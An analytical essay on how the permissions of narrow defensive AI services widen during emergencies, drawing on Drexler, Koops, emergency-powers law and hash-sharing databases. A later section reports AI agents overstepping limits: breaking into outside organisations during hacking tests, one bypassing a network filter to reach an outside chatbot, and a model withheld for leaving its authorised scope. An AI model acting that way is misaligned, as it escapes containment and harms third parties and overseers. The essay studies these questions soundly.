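# Mandate creep in task-limited defensive AI during emergencies

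## Task-limited protective services and what counts as mandate creep

A task-limited protective service is an AI system that guards against one kind of threat, such as a type of malicious software or a pattern of payment fraud. Its operator, the organisation that runs it, decides which tasks it performs, what data it can read, how long it runs and what it may do when it finds something. Mandate creep happens when these permissions grow through steps that each look minor but together change what the service is, and nobody decides on the change as a whole. The problem is worst in emergencies, because an attack in progress gives the operator good reasons to expand the service quickly, and the expanded version may still be running long after the attack has ended.

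Mandate creep resembles what scholars of surveillance and data protection call "function creep". The idea that even very capable AI systems can stay within narrow tasks comes from a different literature, on the safety of advanced AI. This section begins with that literature because a system can only exceed its mandate if the mandate has limits.

### Bounded services and open-ended agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes viewing advanced AI as a growing collection of services rather than as one artificial mind with plans of its own. These services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". An AI system that does this for a defined task is a bounded service. Drexler's standard example is machine translation, in which the system receives a sentence, returns a translation, and stops. It may need to know a good deal of history, chemistry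 or psychology to translate well, but that knowledge doesn't give it a goal beyond translating the sentence.

An open-ended agent has goals about the future state of the world, with no natural stopping point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that such an agent, almost whatever its final goal, would have reason to keep itself running, protect its goals from alteration, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources, since all of these help with nearly any long-range aim. Even an agent with the modest-sounding goal of playing the best possible game of chess could turn every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler accepted the argument but wrote that it applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration, which most practical tasks don't have. A translation system that stopped to acquire more servers would be slower and costlier, so developers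 who optimise for quality and cost would tend to remove that behaviour.

If this is right, a bounded service has no reason of its own to enlarge its permissions, so the pressure to do so must come from elsewhere. Drexler identified the organisations that use such services as one likely source. He wrote that it would be natural for them to pursue goals (more resources, more capability) that the services themselves have no use for.

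The argument depends on developers building narrow systems. An operator can also create a service by giving a general-purpose model a narrow job through instructions and access settings, and then the boundary is about as firm as those settings. Writing about systems that learn by trial and error against a score, Drexler himself warned that "having affordances for control in itself precludes neither accidents nor abuse".

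Protection also fits the model less easily than translation does. Late in the report, Drexler sketched what AI security services might look like, to show that a well-prepared world could live alongside superintelligent agents that do not share human values. Society would first run simulated contests in which highly capable AI systems design attacks and defences, under physical assumptions that favour the attackers but with far greater resources for the defenders. It would then deploy strong defences before it needed them. After that, it would maintain security measures to forestall threats and keep the physical world under enough surveillance to put a reliable upper limit on what untrustworthy actors could do.

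"Ongoing" is hard to reconcile with "bounded times". Drexler could answer that surveillance breaks down into episodes, in each of which the service reads an hour's data, reports and stops. Each episode is then as bounded as the translation of a sentence. But the limits on each episode don't restrict the number of episodes, which the operator chooses. A service that restarts every hour for ten years is permanent in every way that matters to the people it watches.

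Drexler set aside what he called "thorny" questions of human perceptions and objectives and asked what an impartial, purely defensive service would involve. He listed security policy, physical enforcement and the entrenchment of constitutional orders as open questions. He also noted that nominally defensive systems often have offensive uses, which is one reason states find each other's defences alarming. His sketch depends heavily on preparation. He thought well-designed measures could presumably be mild, whereas crude ones might require strong interventions or tight limits on the physical resources people hold. A service that an operator assembles during an attack has had no such preparation, so on Drexler's own reasoning it is more likely to be crude.

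### The four parts of a mandate

Results, resources and time go a long way towards describing what a protective service may do, but they leave something out. A "bounded result" could be a line in a log file or a disconnected machine in an intensive-care ward. For protective services it therefore helps to split the mandate into four parts:

- *Tasks*: the jobs that the operator has given the service.
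- *Data access*: what the service can read.
- *Persistence*: how long it runs and how much it remembers between uses.
- *Action rights*: what it may do in the world, from raising an alert to acting without approval. (Drexler's argument that speed pushes tactical decisions towards machines much more than strategic ones belongs under this heading.)

In a hypothetical example, forty hospitals face a wave of attacks by one family of ransomware, software that encrypts an organisation's files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key. An operator sets up a service that reads the hospitals' network metadata, which shows which machines connected to each other, when, and how much data passed between them, but not what the data contained. The service looks only for this ransomware family, and when it finds a match, its only permitted action is to alert a person on duty. After 90 days, the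 operator switches it off and deletes its records.

| Part of the mandate | At the start | A small step | Much further on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Find one family of ransomware | Find a second family from the same gang | Flag any unusual behaviour, including by staff |
| Data access | Network metadata from 40 hospitals | Add login records | Read messages and patient files |
| Persistence | 90 days, then deletion | One 90-day extension | No end date, full history kept |
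| Action rights | Alerts only | Alerts that name the machine to disconnect | Disconnects machines without asking |

The service can change character well before it reaches the last column. If it adds only login records, the operator can work out which nurse was at which machine at what hour, even though the task is still to defend against ransomware. The amount of data also grows quickly when several limits are loosened together. At the start, the service gathers one kind of record from 40 hospitals for 90 days, which makes 3,600 hospital-days of data. With three kinds of record from 60 hospitals for 360 days, the total is 64,800, counting each kind separately. That is eighteen times as much, although no single limit has grown more than fourfold.

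A service's mandate is what it has permission to do, which may differ from what it is able to do. An operator who swaps in a stronger model without changing any settings has not widened the mandate, even if the new model can infer far more from the same metadata. Drexler's translator is a benign example, since its knowledge grows while its task stays the same. Such a change is less obviously benign in a service that watches people, and the four-part scheme has a gap here because someone who reviewed only the permissions would see no change.

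### Function creep, and whether it is an exception

Hundreds of publications a year use "function creep", usually critically, to describe a system's expansion beyond its original purposes. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) noted that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself, and he defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

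"Transformative" means that the system changes in kind, rather than doing more of the same. "Imperceptibly" qualifies "transformative", so people may notice every single change and still not notice that the changes have added up to a different system. This makes the change contestable, because the argument that should have taken place did not, and people can fairly ask for it now. On Koops's account, someone who cries "function creep" shows that a change which looked linear was not, and calls for a debate about the qualitative difference. A contestable change isn't necessarily wrong, and the debate might still end with everyone content to keep the wider system.

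In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz objects that creep is the normal case, the "modus operandi" of algorithmic systems, because developers build face recognition and similar systems to be repurposed. A system that controls entry to a workplace can later track attendance, and in the pandemic it could also check for face masks. In Kornweitz's view, treating creep as an exception flatters the systems' owners, since it suggests that somebody has the systems under control the rest of the time. Kornweitz also questions the word "proper", because a deviation from purpose presupposes a purpose, and somebody with power decided what it was.

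His most awkward case involves no change to a system. The UN's World Food Programme keeps biometric data on aid recipients in a database called SCOPE, which local partners in conflict areas help to fill. When the programme announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data firm with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data, but the possibility of a new use had alone put people at risk.

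The claim that repurposing is routine weakens Koops's definition less than Kornweitz suggests, as far as frequency goes. Kornweitz supports the claim with cases rather than a count, and a routine practice still needs a definition. The claim does undercut any plan that treats creep as a freak event, so whoever designs the hospital service should assume that people will ask to widen it.

The hospital service has a written mandate, so its actions can be checked against it, but that doesn't make the mandate fair. The operator wrote it, perhaps with the hospitals and quite possibly without the nurses and patients whose traffic the service reads.

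The Syrian case is not mandate creep under this definition, because no permissions expanded. If the hospital operator signed a contract with the police but changed no settings, staff might well start to avoid the network, yet an auditor who compared permissions would find nothing. This is a drawback of defining creep by permissions. The advantage is that people who disagree about everything else can look at the settings and agree on whether they have changed. They could hardly do that for uses that people fear but that don't yet exist.

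The definition of mandate creep also differs from Koops's in one respect. It replaces "imperceptibly" with the procedural condition that nobody decided on the whole change. Whether a change was perceptible is hard to establish afterwards and depends on the observer, since the engineers who changed the settings knew what they had changed. Votes and sign-offs, however, usually leave a record.

### Open decisions, and systems that overstep

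In an earlier version of his abstract, preserved in The Living Library's *The Concept of Function Creep*, Koops asked why authors call the growth of a system "creep" rather than "innovation". For bounded services, the procedural definition gives a fairly plain answer. If the operator publishes a proposal to look for a second family of ransomware, including what this would mean for data access and running time, and the hospitals agree, the result is a new version of the service and not mandate creep, even if the decision was a mistake.

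A system can also exceed its permissions by itself, without any change to them. This is overstepping, which differs from mandate creep, where the operator keeps changing the settings and the service may follow them exactly. In September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to a company statement in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model would also at times reach for external tools even where that might be unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Testing and containment address overstepping, but they don't constrain an operator who is entitled to change the settings.

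Overstepping can turn into creep, though. Suppose a fault in the hospital service's access controls lets it read login records outside its mandate, and it catches an intrusion that way. The operator could fix the fault, or it could add login records to the permitted data because they proved useful. If the operator adds them, reading them is no longer overstepping, but the mandate has expanded in a way that nobody proposed in advance.

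### One large vote, ten small steps

The definition is useful only if it classifies difficult cases sensibly. Suppose first that a parliament debates the hospital service in public for a week, then votes to extend it to 60 hospitals, two families of ransomware and three kinds of record, to drop the end date, and to let the service disconnect machines at night when no one objects in time. This change is large and transformative, but it is not function creep in Koops's sense, because everybody could see what kind of change it was. It is not mandate creep either, because parliament decided on all of it.

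Mandate creep is a complaint about how a service was widened, so a change that legislators openly vote for is not creep. Frightened legislators can still pass bad laws, and a single vote may do more harm than years of gradual expansion that nobody voted on, but opponents of such a law have to argue that the wider service is a bad idea. If the law also grants "such further data as the operator considers necessary", however, parliament has approved a way of widening the service without knowing how wide it will become, and creep can start again from there.

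In the other case there is no vote. Over a year the operator makes ten changes, each with a sensible reason and a signature:

1. a second family of ransomware, because the same gang uses both;
2. login records, to cut down on false alarms;
3. ten more hospitals that share a network supplier with the first forty;
4. a 90-day extension, since attacks are continuing;
5. ten further hospitals that have asked to join;
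6. lists of the programs running on each machine;
7. records kept past the deletion date, for an investigation;
8. alerts that name the machine to disconnect;
9. disconnection by the service itself at night, unless someone objects within ten minutes;
10. automatic renewal of the extension.

The hospitals end up with much the same service that parliament voted for. Nobody concealed anything, and each change was visible to the person who signed it, but nobody looked at their combined effect. This is a clear case of mandate creep. It is also function creep on Koops's definition, provided that "imperceptibly" describes the overall transformation and not the individual steps.

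Deciding whether the steps "together change what the service is" still takes some judgement. One workable test is to compare the first version with the last and ask whether the hospitals would have agreed to the last for the same reasons they agreed to the first. Here they surely would have wanted a separate discussion, at least about the night-time disconnections. Ten updates to the patterns the service uses to recognise the original ransomware would easily pass this test, so the number of steps does not determine whether the service has changed.

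The case is harder when the same official signed all ten changes. She knew about every step, but approving each one separately does not mean she decided on the combined result. She did that only if she had the authority to approve the final version and at some point considered it as a single proposal.

A committee might also review all ten changes together at the end of the year and approve them. The wider service would then be based on a decision, and only the months before it could be called mandate creep. But the committee's choice differs from parliament's. By the time the committee meets, night staff rely on the automatic disconnections, so a refusal would take away a protection that the hospitals already have.

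## Why emergencies push operators to widen a service

Suppose the hospital service from the earlier example is in its sixth week and working as intended. At three o'clock one Friday morning, a different gang uses a payroll clerk's stolen password to enter the network of one of the forty hospitals and copy the hospital's patient records. The gang encrypts nothing, so the service, which looks for one family of ransomware, raises no alert. The login records would have revealed the intruder, since payroll clerks rarely open the radiology archive at that hour, but the service is not permitted to read them. By that evening, the operator has to decide whether to give it permission.

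### From a loss to a wider permission

After the theft, everybody can see the harm done by limiting the service's data. In week five, anyone who wanted to keep the service away from login records could point out that access would expose nurses' hours, and nobody could point to a loss caused by the limit. The nurses still have the same interest in keeping their hours private, but operators now have to weigh it against the theft of the hospital's files.

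Widening an existing service can also be the quickest remedy, even if a second narrow service would intrude less. If the service runs on a general-purpose model, the operator only has to change a setting, whereas a separate product for monitoring logins might take weeks to buy and install.

The gang may try the same trick on the other thirty-nine hospitals over the weekend, so the operator has little time. Engineers can make the change in an hour, but a meeting with staff representatives may take two weeks to arrange. The people who would be harmed are therefore likely to be absent when the operator decides.

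Fear of blame also pushes operators to widen a service. If the operator refuses and the gang strikes again on Sunday, a journalist can name the person who refused. If the operator agrees, the harm to the nurses arrives slowly and in small amounts, and perhaps nobody traces it back to Friday. R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains.

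Fear of blame can also discourage action. *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) describes experiments in which many people judged a harmful act to be worse than an equally harmful failure to act. Taken alone, that would make an operator more afraid of overreaching than of standing by. The finding probably applies poorly to protective services, since people expect a guard to intervene. It should matter more when overreach has an obvious victim, such as a hospital ward whose monitors the service disconnected.

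The financial crisis of 2008 shows how quickly a government can be blamed for inaction. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule compare the American government's handling of that crisis with its response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. In September 2008 the Treasury asked Congress for authority to spend about $700 billion on mortgage-related assets. The House of Representatives rejected the plan on 29 September, and the stock market fell even more sharply than it had on the day the crisis broke. Congress passed a modified version within two weeks of the original proposal. Commentators had overwhelmingly urged Congress to take its time, yet within weeks critics were attacking the administration for acting too slowly.

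Operators also have a sound reason to widen a service that is unrelated to blame. Attackers who learn a service's scope know what to avoid. If the ransomware gang switches to stolen passwords, the original service can keep doing its assigned task perfectly while protecting the hospitals less and less, and an operator who adds login records is responding to the gang's new method. But the gang can switch again, perhaps to a flaw in a supplier's software, and the service would then still be reading login records to catch a method that nobody uses any more.

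### The widening calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the decision turns on. Suppose that adding login records has a 10% chance of averting a $50m loss, which makes it worth $5m. It costs $1m now, and it harms other people by $0.3m a month until somebody withdraws the permission. The withdrawal rate is the chance per month that this happens. If the rate stays constant, the permission lasts on average for one divided by the rate, in months, so the whole calculation is:

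net result = (chance × loss averted) − cost now − (monthly harm ÷ withdrawal rate)

If the withdrawal rate falls from 0.5 to 0.02, the permission lasts fifty months on average instead of two, and the lasting harm rises from $0.6m to $15m. The last column of the table shows the result for an operator that gets the full benefit and pays the full cost but bears only 5% of the harm.

| Withdrawal rate | Average life of the permission | Harm to others | Net result for everyone | Net result for the operator |
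|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 months | $0.6m | +$3.4m | +$3.97m |
| 0.075 | 13 months | $4m | 0 | +$3.8m |
| 0.02 | 50 months | $15m | −$11m | +$3.25m |

Widening the service benefits people overall only if the withdrawal rate is above 0.075 a month. The operator's own result hardly changes, and it would refuse only if the rate fell below 0.00375, which would make the widening last about 22 years on average. Between those two rates, an operator that follows its own interest widens the service and leaves people worse off overall. At a rate of 0.02, the operator would have to bear about 27% of the harm to have a reason to refuse.

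On the Friday evening nobody knows the withdrawal rate, and using an average of the possible rates understates the expected harm. Suppose the operator thinks rates of 0.5 and 0.02 are equally likely. Their average is 0.26, which implies a harm of about $1.2m and makes widening look worthwhile. But the average of the harms at the two rates is $7.8m, so widening loses money. With these figures, widening stops being worthwhile once the chance that the permission is the lasting kind, with a rate of 0.02, exceeds about 24%.

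The calculation counts the benefit only once, but a permission can keep averting losses. If reading login records had a 0.6% chance of averting a $50m loss in each later month, it would be worth $0.3m a month, enough to offset the harm it caused. A low withdrawal rate is therefore not proof of a mistake, because the permissions may still be useful. But an operator that bears 5% of the harm would also keep the permission if the monthly chance were twenty times smaller.

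Blame widens the gap, because an operator can be blamed for refusing to widen its service even when widening would not have helped. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the gang strikes again, and that an operator that had refused would then lose $10m in contracts and reputation. An operator that had widened its service and failed to stop the attack could say that it did what it could, and would lose nothing. Widening then saves the operator an expected $3m in losses from blame, even if login records would not stop a single attack. At a withdrawal rate of 0.02, the operator ends up $1.25m ahead, while everyone together is $16m worse off, not counting the losses from blame, which mostly move business from one firm to another. This assumes that the public completely forgives a failed attempt. If the operator would still lose $5m after one, the saving falls to $1.5m and the useless widening no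 longer pays.

### The case for deferring to whoever has to act

Constitutional lawyers have argued for decades about a similar question, which is how far courts or legislators should trust a government that asks for more power during an emergency. Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, distinguish two positions. On the accommodation view, courts should relax constitutional limits in an emergency so that the executive can act with force and speed. On the strict view, the rules stay the same, although a court may still permit more than usual because the government's interest in acting is stronger. Posner and Vermeule reject the strict view, and in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) they ask judges to uphold emergency measures that have any rational basis.

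They argue mainly that security officials are likely to judge emergency measures better than courts. Lawson summarizes their reasoning in *Ordinary Powers in Extraordinary Times*, a sympathetic review of the book. Judges know less about threats than security officials do, and precedent guides them poorly because each emergency differs from the one before. Wrongly blocking a measure can also do much more harm in an emergency. A judge who mistakenly insists on a warrant in peacetime may spoil a drug raid, while the same mistake in wartime may let a plot to destroy buildings in New York go ahead.

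A larger threatened loss strengthens the case for widening. If the loss were $160m instead of $50m, a 10% chance of averting it would be worth $16m, and widening would break even at a withdrawal rate of 0.02. A large enough threat can therefore justify a permission that lasts for years. The operator's expertise is a weaker justification. The operator probably knows better than any outsider how likely another attack is and how much damage it would do, but it is no better at judging how much the monitoring burdens a nurse or how long the permission will last.

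Posner and Vermeule, replying to the law professor Mark Tushnet, also explained the sudden support for security measures after an attack without relying on panic. They described it as a recalculation, since the 2001 attacks had revealed that better security would save thousands of lives rather than hundreds. The hospital operator can reason the same way. If it estimated in week five that widening the service had a 2% chance of averting a $50m loss, widening was worth $1m, exactly what it cost, and refusing was right. The operator learned something about the gang's methods from the theft, and if the chance is now 10%, it has good reason to change its mind.

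Posner and Vermeule accept that officials panic, but they doubt that people in a panic can restrain themselves with laws. They add that fear is often the correct response to a threat.

Defenders of the strict view also appeal to the ratchet effect, the claim that powers gained in a crisis shrink afterwards but not to their former level. In the calculation, this corresponds to assuming a low withdrawal rate. Posner and Vermeule object that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets powers rise but stops them from falling, and that the theory makes implausible assumptions about the rationality of people who consent to such changes. They attribute the long growth of executive power to technology and demography, and point out that individual rights have expanded too.

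For a bounded service, the calculation suggests a possible candidate for the missing mechanism. The operator can withdraw the permission but has little reason to, because other people bear 95% of the harm. The objection about rationality also applies poorly here, because citizens who foresaw a ratchet could tell their representatives to refuse, whereas nobody consulted the nurses.

Posner and Vermeule argue that, in governments, voters punish leaders who keep power they no longer need. A hostile review of their work in the magazine The Austrian quotes them as saying that a president would "very probably" not be able to hold on to emergency powers after normal times return. Elections make the official who causes the harm bear more of it, which in the calculation means raising the operator's share above 5%. The company that runs the hospital service has no voters, and its customers are the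 hospitals rather than the people it watches.

Even voters may not help people who are outnumbered. Vermeule and Posner (2006), in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, deny that majorities are more likely to mistreat minorities in emergencies than at other times. *Democratic Failure and Emergencies*, a reply in the *Virginia Law Review*, reports that they concede minorities may well lose in emergencies, since they lose in normal times too. If they are right, the operator's 5% share of the harm is no smaller in an emergency than in normal times. But an emergency brings many more decisions to widen the service, and the operator makes all of them while bearing the same small share.

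### Lawmaking after 9/11 and in 2008

Posner and Vermeule compare the crises of 2001 and 2008 and argue that, for structural reasons, oversight bodies will nearly always respond late. In both crises, a visible event revealed a complex threat that most people knew little about. Experts disagreed and could not explain themselves to politicians. The general view was then that the executive needed more discretion, and Congress granted it. Before a crisis, legislators have neither the information nor the motive to prepare, and once it begins they are too numerous and too slow to manage it. Posner and Vermeule quote the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who wrote that legislatures and courts "come too late".

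Court review came even later, with the Supreme Court first ruling on the merits of presidential power over counterterrorism in June 2004, some 33 months after the attacks. If the hospital operator's new permission went without serious review for that long, the harm to others would have reached about $10m. Review also achieved less than the headlines suggested. The Court's rulings against the government in 2006 and 2008 gave detainees only further legal process and did not order anyone's release.

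The financial crisis also shows how a grant of power can widen after the vote. Most people understood the programme Congress authorised to be about bad mortgage assets, but the Treasury used the money to buy shares in banks and rescue carmakers. Posner and Vermeule think both uses were lawful, or at least very plausibly so, because the statute let the Treasury buy almost any financial instrument and defined a financial institution as "any institution", with banks and insurers as examples. If they are right, the vote limited the Treasury much less than it seemed to.

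After the 2001 attacks, the Bush administration claimed inherent powers and defied existing statutes, including limits on surveillance. In the 2008 financial crisis it dropped such claims and went to Congress. Posner and Vermeule attribute the change to the administration's loss of popularity and credibility, and to more visible and divisive questions about who would gain and who would pay. So an operator bears more of the harm it causes when the people harmed can see it and respond. Taxpayers in 2008 knew they would pay, while the immigrants detained after 9/11 had far less political influence. Secrecy about who a widened service affects should therefore make widening easier.

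Legislatures can still grant less than an executive asks for in an emergency. Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, traced three statutes and found that the executive received substantially less than it requested each time. Days after 9/11, the White House asked for authority to use force to "deter and pre-empt" any future terrorism or aggression, and Congress limited it to those responsible for the attacks and those who sheltered them. The administration later asked for power to detain foreigners indefinitely without judicial review, and Congress allowed seven days, with review. After the London bombings of July 2005, the British government sought to hold terrorism suspects for up to ninety days and lost the vote. Vermeule argues that urgency and solidarity help opponents as well as governments, because a government that needs a law quickly has to make concessions.

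Bargaining of this kind would reduce the monthly harm in the calculation. If hospital staff could insist that the service read login records only for accounts with access to patient files, the harm might fall from $0.3m a month to $0.1m, and widening would be worthwhile at any withdrawal rate above 0.025. But an operator that can change the settings alone has nobody to bargain with. Vermeule's three cases also cover only laws passed within a year of an attack, so they are evidence of how much power a government gets, not how long it keeps it. His thesis is that emergencies don't systematically push legislators past the ideal level. He doesn't claim that the emergency laws were about right, and his thesis is compatible with large errors in both directions.

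### What the critics would change in the calculation

Critics often object that Posner and Vermeule assume a tradeoff between security and liberty, when giving up liberty may bring no security. Even Lawson, who agrees with Posner and Vermeule, grants that some policies sacrifice a good deal of liberty for little or no gain. The useless login monitoring that protects the operator from blame would be such a policy. Overseers who defer to the operator have no good way to detect it, because an operator who widens the service to avoid blame will give the same reasons as one who widens it to stop an attack, and may sincerely believe them.

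Holmes (2009), in *In Case of Emergency*, argues that rules constraining the executive can make it more effective against terrorism. He accepts that officials who follow emergency rules slavishly may respond badly. But security resources are scarce and threats are many, so a measure that improves protection in one respect can weaken it in another. Krygier (2011), reviewing Holmes in *Jurisprudence for Emergencies*, credits him with showing that constraint and effectiveness often only seem to conflict.

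"Often" seems about right, but the calculation omits the cost of diverting analysts from other work. If chasing alerts about odd logins leaves them less time for ransomware, and the chance of a $50m ransomware loss rises by four percentage points, widening the service adds an expected cost of $2m. At a withdrawal rate of 0.5, the net result falls from $3.4m to $1.4m. A rule that the operator must state what it will stop doing before it adds a task would reveal that cost, and a busy operator might welcome it. But where only the login records would have caught the thief, a rule against reading them does reduce security.

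*Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, starts from deference to officials but would end it when there is reason to believe they are lying about an emergency or have grossly exaggerated its nature, severity or duration. This matters here because the operator supplies most of the figures in the calculation. If the true chance of averting the loss is 1%, widening is worth $0.5m, which is less than its $1m cost even if the operator withdraws it the next day. A good withdrawal procedure therefore doesn't prevent the harm from an inflated estimate. The essay would also have judges review the facts behind an emergency. For the hospitals, this would mean showing someone outside the company the evidence that the gang was likely to return.

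Checking whether an operator is honest won't reveal its sincere mistakes. The review in *The Austrian* raises this problem with presidents, who may sincerely serve the public but have radically mistaken beliefs about what is good for it. Similarly, an operator that has just lost 80,000 records may sincerely overestimate the chance that it will happen again. Comparing its past estimates with what later happened would help more than questioning its motives, but few operators will have been through enough emergencies to make that comparison.

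### When the AI is the suspected danger

In the summer of 2026 several AI developers responded to emergencies by pausing work rather than widening their services. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in a training run slipped past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached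 three real organisations during misconfigured tests. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Whether an emergency pushes operators to widen or restrict an AI service probably depends on where people think the threat is. When a gang attacks from outside, expanding the service looks like the remedy. When the AI itself has done the damage, expanding it seems to increase the threat, and the quickest way to appear responsible is to switch something off. Urgency, fear and blame are present in both cases. A developer that carried on after its agents had broken into another company could not justify that decision if they did it again.

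The calculation suggests a second reason, which would apply even if nobody were frightened. Damage by a developer's own agents is easy to trace, so the developer bears far more than 5% of the harm, through investigations, lost customers and possible lawsuits. At a withdrawal rate of 0.02, bearing more than 27% of the harm was enough to make the hospital operator refuse. A developer whose system has broken into real companies could plausibly bear more than that, and would then have reason to narrow the system's permissions.

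The two explanations predict different responses when a protective service harms people without attracting public attention. Suppose the hospital service wrongly flags dozens of night nurses as intruders, and their managers quietly discipline them. The service is the source of the danger, but the operator bears hardly any of the harm. If operators respond to where the threat comes from, this one should narrow the service as soon as it learns of the errors. If they respond to how much of the harm falls on them, it will probably leave the service unchanged until a newspaper reports the errors. The 2026 cases don't show which explanation is right, because the developers were both the source of the danger and the obvious party to blame.

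The comparison is also imperfect because the developers restricted their own training and testing, and none of them was running a protective service for a client under attack. No one has counted the incidents after which a developer restricted nothing, because those attract less attention.

The August restrictions were also short. A developer loses training time every week a pause lasts, so it has a strong reason to resume, whereas the hospital operator loses almost nothing by reading login records for another month. Restrictions should therefore tend to be shorter than expansions, even when both begin under equal pressure. The September pause may be an exception, since OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

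The same incident can create pressure to restrict one AI system and to widen another's access. If runaway agents from an AI developer broke into the forty hospitals, the developer would be under pressure to restrict its agents. The hospitals would see it as an outside attack, and by the evening someone would propose letting the protective service read the login records.

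## How the permitted tasks widen

Login records would give the hospital service more data for the job it already has. The operator may also want to give it another job, such as spotting data theft or catching staff who open the files of famous patients. The cost of adding a job depends largely on how the service works, and a cheap change may not need the budget and meeting that an expensive one would.

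### What a new task costs

Suppose engineers trained a special-purpose detector on recordings of several thousand attacks by one ransomware family. For each hour of network traffic, it gives the probability that this family is active. It can't look for data theft because nothing in its training concerned it. To add that task, the engineers have to collect and label examples, retrain the detector, measure how often it raises false alarms on ordinary hospital traffic, and install the new version. Say this takes four months and costs $1m.

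Suppose the operator runs a general-purpose language model, which learned about ransomware, stolen passwords and much else from its training text and follows written instructions. A paragraph of instructions tells it to look for one ransomware family and report nothing else. The operator can give it a second task the same day by adding "and signs that somebody is copying patient files". If the supplier's contract forbids the new task, lawyers also have to change a clause, which may take weeks but needs no engineering.

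The earlier calculation shows how the cost of adding a task affects the operator's decision. Suppose a new task has a 1% chance of averting a $50m loss, which makes it worth $0.5m. It harms other people by $0.3m a month and has a monthly withdrawal rate of 0.075, so the expected harm totals $4m, of which the operator bears 5%, or $0.2m. If the task costs $1m to add, the operator would lose $0.7m and so doesn't add it. If it costs $20,000, the operator gains $0.28m and adds it, but the net loss to everyone, including the operator, is $3.52m. The high engineering cost had been preventing harmful additions, although nobody designed it to. It would also prevent some additions whose benefits exceed their harms, such as a task with the same $0.5m benefit that harmed others by only $0.1m in total.

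Cheap changes also come in smaller steps, because an operator that only has to edit a paragraph can add one task every two weeks. If the change cost $1m, the operator would probably bundle several tasks into one project and ask someone senior to approve it, which is close to a decision on all the tasks together.

The work of testing whether the service does the new task well hasn't shrunk nearly as much. Suppose the hospitals have 20,000 machines, and the service wrongly flags one in 10,000 a day while it looks for one ransomware family, which makes two false alarms a day. If the operator changes the instruction to "any unusual behaviour" and the error rate rises to one in 200, the night staff get 100. Measuring this before switching the task on would restore some of the old restraint on adding tasks, but the software doesn't require it.

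### From child abuse images to terrorist videos

A special-purpose tool can be just as easy to redirect if its task is defined by a list. In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA to find copies of known images of child sexual abuse. The program shrinks a picture, removes the colour, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes within each square. The resulting numbers form a fingerprint, or hash, that stays nearly the same if the picture is resized or recompressed. A platform computes the fingerprint of each upload and compares it with those of known images.

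Nothing in this procedure is specific to children, so whoever controls the list of fingerprints decides what the system searches for, and changing the list takes no new engineering. Unlike a general model, though, the method only finds copies of material somebody has already identified.

After the attacks in Paris in November 2015 and Brussels in March 2016, European and American officials pressed the large platforms to remove terrorist propaganda faster. On 5 December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of fingerprints for the most extreme terrorist images and videos they had removed. They said they would share no personal information and that matches would not be removed automatically, because each company would judge them under its own rules. In June 2017 the four companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which now runs the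 database. They used the United Nations Security Council's list of sanctioned terrorist groups to decide whose material counted, so the database covered mostly material from Islamic State, al-Qaeda and their allies.

| Date | Occasion | What the companies added |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Pressure after Paris and Brussels | Images and videos from terrorist groups |
| March 2019 | A gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live | More than 800 visually distinct versions of his video |
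| October 2019 | An attack in Halle, Germany, also streamed live | First use of a standing procedure for sharing fingerprints of an attacker's own footage |
| July 2021 | A review of the database's scope | Attackers' manifestos, publications with terrorist branding, and links to terrorist material |

The Christchurch gunman belonged to no group on the UN list. The companies made an exception for his video within hours, and few people would have wanted them to hold a consultation first. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies in the first day, 1.2 million of them at upload. Because the companies shared fingerprints, the other platforms did not have to find every re-edited version themselves. The exception then became a standing procedure. The 2021 additions, by contrast, followed complaints from critics that the UN list largely left out white supremacist violence. The forum commissioned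 papers from outside experts and published them with its proposals. This came fairly close to an open decision, but the member companies still made it, and governments and civil society groups sit on a committee that can only advise.

The companies copied the technique into a second database and kept the child abuse lists separate, so the original service didn't really grow. Mandate creep, as defined here, happened inside the second database, whose coverage expanded from listed groups to unlisted attackers and then to documents and links. The move from the first database to the second is closer to the repurposing that Kornweitz considers normal.

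Extending fingerprint matching from child abuse images to terrorist content also made the task harder. Possessing child abuse images is a crime in most countries whatever the reason, but a recruiter, a news programme and a war-crimes investigator may all post the same execution video, and the fingerprint matches every copy. Evelyn Douek, in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), criticised platforms for extending this kind of cooperation from child abuse to terrorism without comparable outside scrutiny.

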